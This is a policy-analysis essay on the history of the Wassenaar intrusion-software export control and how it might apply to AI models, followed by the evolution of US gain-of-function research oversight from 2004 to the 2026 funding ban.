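After the Arab uprisings of 2011, reporters found that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights abuses. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes two of these tools, FinFisher and Remote Control System, the second made by the Italian company Hacking Team. FinFisher could copy a phone's messages and photos and record its calls. In 2012 researchers found that the United Arab Emirates had used both products against the activist Ahmed Mansoor.

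At the time, the Wassenaar list had no entry for spyware, although some products needed a licence because they contained encryption. Britain proposed a control on what it called "offensive cyber tools". The campaign group Privacy International took this to mean malware that governments use to extract data from a device and take control of it (Omanovic, 2013, *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*). France proposed a separate control on equipment that monitors internet traffic. The members' official reason for the controls, quoted in the trade newsletter WTTL (2013), was that surveillance tools may be "detrimental to international and regional security and stability".

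### What the control covers

The list defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside.

An exploit for Tern, the hypothetical document reader, fits this definition if it gets past the random memory placement on a well-defended hospital computer. The simpler exploit for an undefended computer might not fit, because it has no countermeasure to defeat.

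Nobody needs a licence to export intrusion software itself. If they did, a traveller with an infected laptop would be an arms-control problem. The control instead applies to:

- hardware and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- technology, meaning technical knowledge such as designs and instructions, for developing, producing or using that hardware and software
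- technology for developing intrusion software.

The list has no legal force until each member writes it into national law, which the EU did in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015). Exporters then have to work out whether their product fits the description. If it does, they apply to their government for a licence, which it can grant or refuse.

### Three exports

The members wanted to control trade such as the sale of a spyware platform to a foreign interior ministry. Officers using the platform choose their targets on a console, a server infects the targets' phones, and a hidden program on each phone sends back messages. The hidden program is intrusion software, which is not itself controlled. The console and the server are controlled because their purpose is to operate and deliver it.

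A second company sells a foreign hospital a penetration-testing tool to use on the hospital's own network. Much like the spyware platform, the tool builds exploits, delivers them and controls the machines it has broken into. The 2013 wording therefore covers it too, even though the hospital has agreed to the attack.

The third export is an email from a researcher in Germany to Tern's American makers. It explains how to turn the crash into control of a well-defended computer, and has a working exploit attached. The exploit is not controlled, but the explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence to send it. Posting the same explanation on a public website would need no licence, because the controls do not apply to published information. The wording therefore made it harder to send the explanation privately, which gives the makers time to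 write a patch, than to publish it, which also informs attackers.

### The American proposal of 2015

The United States took longer than the EU to act. In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which set out how it would apply the control. The Bureau confirmed that the new entries included penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Companies would need a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no other exceptions, and would have to hand over source code on request.

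Officials would look favourably on some applications, such as those to supply an American company's subsidiary in most countries. But they would normally refuse applications for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". (A rootkit hides an attacker's presence on a computer.) This part of the proposal came closest to a capability threshold, and it would have seriously hampered defenders. For example, a bank needs a tool that can attack through an unknown flaw to test whether its network would survive such an attack.

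The Bureau admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research. It estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to complete, not counting the wait for an answer, which could matter far more to a team trying to stop an attack in progress. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, so a security company might have needed a licence for some discussions between its own employees.

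The proposed rule drew almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters raised one or more of three objections: the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately, licensing would burden legitimate security work, and the control on technology could cripple research. Some supporters of export controls shared the last concern. Privacy International complained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the proposed language lacked "strong and clear protections" for research.

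The government could have added exceptions to its own rule, but it decided that the problem was in the Wassenaar text and went back to renegotiate it.

### The exemptions of 2017

The members agreed on three changes in December 2017. They changed the loose phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes a spyware console more precisely. They also exempted software that only provides basic updates and, most importantly for researchers, technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

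The German researcher can now email Tern's makers without a licence. The members fixed the control, which describes a capability, by adding an exemption that depends on why the researcher sends the explanation. A researcher who sold the same text to a foreign spyware company might still need a licence.

The change helped the penetration-testing company less. The exemption covers technology but not the tools themselves, and some governments seem to use the control to regulate advanced testing tools and exploits, according to Bromley and Maletta's *Export Controls and Spyware* (2025). It is also unclear how the rules apply to a tester who writes an exploit to check a client's defences but never reports the flaw to the software's makers, according to Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026). Britain published guidance on the control in 2015, but no other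 country has published guidance specifically on its scope.

Correcting the text took four years because every member had to agree. It would probably take longer now, because Russia is one of the 42 members and agreement on new controls has become harder since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025 the EU for the first time added items to its own list that the international groups had not adopted.

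### The American rule of 2021

The United States finally adopted the control in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. The new rule came with an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies export to most destinations without a licence. Whether the exception applies depends mainly on the buyer and the purpose. For an American penetration-testing tool, it works roughly like this:

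| Buyer | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A private company in Japan | No |
| A private hospital in China | No, because medical institutions get favourable treatment |
| Another private company in China | Yes, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A Chinese government agency | Yes |
| Anyone in Iran | Yes |
| Anyone who the seller has reason to know will use it without the system owner's permission | Yes |

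The last row contains the distinction that the 2013 text lacked, which is whether the system's owner has agreed.

To use the exception, a seller has to establish many facts, including whether a foreign buyer belongs to the state. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and predicts that it will be useful for only a narrow set of exports. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), expected companies to need more analysis and record-keeping. A large security company can hire lawyers for this, but a two-person firm may turn down foreign customers instead. The Bureau, by contrast, expected the rule to have minimal impact. It made some changes in May 2022 after another round of comments.

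### Licences and prosecutions

EU governments reported between 7 and 25 licences or applications a year for intrusion-software systems from 2015 to 2022. In 2017 they granted 16 licences and refused 13. If those figures cover separate applications, governments refused 45% of applications, compared with about 11% for equipment that intercepts mobile phone calls. So the control stopped some sales, at least for a time, but the figures do not show whether the refused products were spyware or testing tools.

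The control also covers most known spyware makers. Bromley and Maletta identified 43, and all but two are in countries that apply the Wassenaar list or the EU's version of it. The other two are in China, on which they had fewer sources. A government that wants to stop a sale can therefore usually do so.

Human Rights Watch asked every EU country for its licensing data, and 12 refused or did not reply, including France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain. Bulgaria's data showed that in 2022 the country had licensed exports of intrusion software, phone interception systems or both to the authorities in Azerbaijan. Researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists. The EU's annual reports would not have revealed these exports, because they list product types separately from destinations.

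Prosecutions are rare. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher executives with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. French judges have pursued executives of another company, Amesys, over sales to Libya and Egypt, but for complicity in torture rather than breaking export rules. The executives deny the charges.

The United States has relied more on naming companies. In November 2021 it put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. It added Intellexa and Cytrox, which sell a rival product, in 2023. Officials had to show only that a company was acting against American security or foreign policy interests, not that its product met a technical description.

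### Does the control cover AI models?

No government appears to have applied the intrusion-software control to an AI model. The Commerce Department relied on other powers when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule for items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The department issued the order in a letter to one company, so it did not have to define a level of hacking ability that other developers could check their models against.

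The 2013 wording would fit most models badly. It covers software "specially designed" to generate or deliver intrusion software, and even Astra, which is rated Critical, is a general-purpose model. GPT-6 Cyber is a more plausible candidate because OpenAI trained it for security work. An exploit that a model wrote for a foreign customer would not be controlled, but an explanation of how to write one might be.

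Governments disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use a model or a spyware console over the internet, without downloading it, counts as an export. The Bureau had said in three opinions since 2009 that remote access to software is not an export unless the user also receives source code or technology, but the June letter treated it as one. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government had lifted the restrictions by 3 July, which left the legal question open (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow*).

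Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could instead publish a control with technical parameters for the models that concern it. Developers would then know which models were controlled, but officials would have to solve the problem that the drafters could not solve in 2013.

### Description or purpose

The critics' central claim is that no description of a capability can separate attack from defence, and the history of the control supports them. Although the drafters had a particular product in mind, their wording also covered hospital security tests and bug reports. The renegotiated text narrowed the control on tools, but it protected disclosure by referring to what people were doing with the information.

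Defenders of export controls reply that licensing was always meant to consider the buyer and the purpose, and that the description only determines who has to apply. Twenty-seven states have endorsed a voluntary code of practice under which governments should license intrusion tools only for a specific user and a "defined lawful and legitimate purpose". Israel and India, home to 16 of the 43 spyware makers, have not endorsed it.

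I think the defenders are right that rules about users and purposes can make the distinction, and the American exception shows how to write such a rule. But these rules depend on checks that buyers comply. A police force can buy spyware to catch kidnappers and then use it on journalists, and the government that granted the licence may never find out. The EU also has a catch-all power over unlisted surveillance products that may be intended for repression. By March 2026 there were no reports that any member state had used it, and Bromley and Brockmann think the EU's wording may be part of the reason.

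An AI developer with a trusted-access scheme is better placed than a licensing office because it can see what its customers do. But American export rules generally do not cover published software, so a developer could avoid this kind of control by publishing its model's weights.

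## Hazardous biology: limits set by lists and expert review

The intrusion-software control relied on a description alone. In 2012, American officials combined a description with a list to limit dangerous biological research. A project needed special review only if it used one of 15 named agents (microbes or toxins) and might produce one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. Either condition alone would have covered much harmless work. Experts then judged whether anyone could misuse the results of a project that met both conditions.

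### The seven experiments of concern

Most of the effects come from the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004. The scientists who wrote it found that no American body had the authority to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse before it took place. They proposed reviewing any experiment that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
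- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen evade diagnostic tests
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Researchers would state on a form whether they thought their project belonged in one of these classes. Biosafety committees, which about 400 institutions already had, would approve most projects and send the doubtful ones to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The review would apply regardless of who funded the work. For publication, the report favoured relying on scientists and journals, because vague government categories could discourage research on defences.

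The government set up the advisory panel the report had recommended, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which proposed its own system of oversight in 2007. According to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still received no official response in late 2011, when two papers on bird flu made the subject urgent.

### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments clearly fell into at least one of the 2004 classes, and NIH had funded both. Yet the board saw the results only after the teams had submitted their papers to *Science*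 and *Nature*.

The board could advise but had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the risk of misuse. Flu researchers then agreed to pause this kind of work, and the pause lasted about a year.

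In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. On 30 March the board supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

The board said the revised papers did not seem to give information that would immediately enable misuse, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. It also cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, gave a practical reason too, saying there was no good international way to send the missing details to the people who needed them and no agency willing to take on the job. American and Dutch export rules were another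 obstacle. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board had new information when it reversed its recommendation, so the reversal does not show that the first recommendation was careless. But the board had recommended removing details from the papers before anyone knew whether that could work. Removing them would also not have reduced the risk of an accidental release, since both laboratories already had the altered viruses. A review before the experiments could have addressed both misuse and accidental release.

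### From 15 agents to any agent

The government issued its first policy on this kind of research on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. The 15 agents included highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The rules have changed several times since then:

| Rule | What it covers | Who decides, and when | What happens to work over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
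| March 2012 policy | 15 named agents, seven effects | The funding agency, for both proposed and current projects | A plan to reduce the risk, changes to the work, or loss of funding |
| 2014 policy for institutions | The same agents and effects | The researcher flags the project, a university committee reviews it and the agency approves the plan | The same |
| October 2014 pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | The funding agency, before it awards new money | No new funding, and a request to stop current work |
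| 2017 framework | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, named or not | The agency refers a proposal to a department panel, then decides whether to fund it | Funding with conditions, or none |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents combined with effects, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens, named or not | The researcher and university, then the agency, and also its department for pandemic pathogens | Funding with conditions, or none |
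| May 2025 order | Seven effects on any infectious agent or toxin, if serious harm to society could follow | Funding agencies, including for work already under way | Suspension or loss of funding |
| July 2026 policy | Seven effects on any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | The researcher and university, then a single outside panel that advises the agency before funding | A ban on federal funding |

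The 2014 pause followed safety lapses at government laboratories as well as the dispute over bird flu. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). "Gain of function" means giving an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of this research is harmless, so the policies have had to define which research is dangerous.

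The 2017 framework relied on a description of pandemic pathogens instead of a list. Only the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, set up a review process under it. Reason (2025) reports that, according to critics, the department's review panel considered only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them. The department did not publish the panel's assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether few projects were dangerous or NIH referred too few.

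In one disputed project, NIH-funded researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology altered a bat coronavirus and found that it could infect human cells. Some critics argued that both the 2014 pause and the 2017 review should have covered the work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied. Whether a virus counts as "enhanced" depends on what it is compared with, and the same is true of whether an AI model provides uplift.

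The 2024 policy combined a list with a description. Its first category covered research that might have certain effects on listed agents, including all the "select agents" whose possession the government already regulated. The second covered research on any pathogen, listed or not, that might turn it into a pandemic threat. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

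### The 2026 ban

Trump's order required agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It describes the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

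The seven effects are similar to those of 2004. They include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Agencies cannot fund a project that has a "substantial risk" of producing any of these effects if the result could seriously harm society. If a project "could potentially" produce one, an outside panel reviews it, and the researchers must change the experiment so that it stays within the permitted limit. Earlier policies mostly allowed work over the limit to continue under conditions.

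The policy does not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial. Suppose experts think an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible. That is probably enough to require a review, because the policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood". But whether the government can pay for the work depends on whether 5% is also substantial.

### The researcher judges first

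Under the 2004 proposal, the 2014 policy for institutions and the 2026 policy, the scientist who wants to do a project is the first to judge whether it is dangerous. AI developers similarly judge their own models. A scientist may miss a danger outside their specialty, and has a reason to prefer the answer that avoids months of review.

The best defence of this arrangement is that the researcher knows the experiment better than anyone else and is the first to see an unexpected result. A national panel also could not read every grant application in biology. The 2026 policy keeps the researcher's judgement but adds checks. The university must certify the researcher's answer, and the funding agency must review it for every proposal it is considering. The outside panel can audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If the university and the agency both missed a mistake, a random audit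 would therefore miss it at least three times out of four.

Enforcement relies more on heavy penalties than on audits. A researcher whose work unexpectedly crosses the limit must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise the problem, both the researcher and the university can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties discourage false answers, but they also give honest scientists a reason to avoid any project that might later look dangerous.

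### Work without federal money

The 2004 report recommended that review apply to companies as well as universities, but the policies that followed were mainly conditions on federal funding. A company that took no federal money could therefore do an experiment that a university could not. A 2023 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that the private sector does a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

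The 2026 policy narrows this gap slightly by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science funding to report any privately funded work that meets the definitions. Companies without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law.

The select-agent rules are law and apply to anyone who holds a listed agent, including private laboratories, whoever funds the work. In 2023 the programme had 226 registered organisations and 8,599 registered people. But the rules mainly govern who can hold an agent and how securely they keep it, and they do not cover a newly discovered virus until officials add it to the list.

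Extending the ban to private work could also push some of it abroad, as the Congressional Research Service warns. A company may be able to move an experiment more easily than a university could. This risk is a reason for international standards, which the 2004 report also recommended, but it does little to justify treating two American laboratories differently because of who funds them.

### Agents that nobody has listed

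No list written in 2012 could have named the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose a university team had found an unknown bat virus that year and wanted to learn what would make it spread between people. The 2012 policy would not have covered the project, however dangerous the result might be. The 2017 framework could have covered it if the agency thought the altered virus was likely to cause a pandemic. The 2026 policy covers it even if a pandemic is unlikely, because serious damage to farming or the economy also counts.

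A researcher can check a list in a minute and get the same answer as everyone else. Without one, the researcher has to predict what an experiment will do and how badly society could suffer. ASPR, the government's health preparedness office, describes the 2026 policy as a "single, clear standard" in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter rules, thinks it could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

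Frequent revision would make a list less likely to miss something. The 2004 report recommended that its advisory board periodically update the experiments of concern, and the law requires officials to review the select-agent list at least every two years. But an update cannot add an agent nobody knows about. The 2024 policy handled this better by keeping a list for familiar agents and adding a description for new ones with pandemic potential.

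Computers can now help design biological agents that do not exist in nature. The 2026 policy generally allows purely computational research, including the design of such agents, but applies once someone proposes to make one that would meet its definitions. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

### The cost to protective research

Scientists sometimes have to study a dangerous change in a virus in order to defend against it. Supporters of gain-of-function research say it can show which mutations to watch for and which vaccines to stockpile. Opponents say that safer methods, such as computer modelling and work on universal vaccines, could provide many of the same benefits. No single database records laboratory accidents, so nobody has a good estimate of how often an altered virus might escape. This is partly why neither side can settle the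 matter by calculation.

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said the 2026 policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. Reviewers are supposed to weigh the benefits for new treatments, and the outside panel can complete an urgent review within 30 days.

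These exceptions may not help a project that looks dangerous only because the definition is broad. Huxiu reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But scientists testing a new drug need to know how easily the bacteria become resistant to it, and resistance is one of the seven effects. Some of the other paused projects were about antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

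Agencies were supposed to publish detailed guidance by mid-November 2026. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still told researchers to watch for it, and listed NIH-flagged projects as paused until it was published. By then, some tuberculosis researchers had waited more than a year to learn whether their work would be classed as dangerous.
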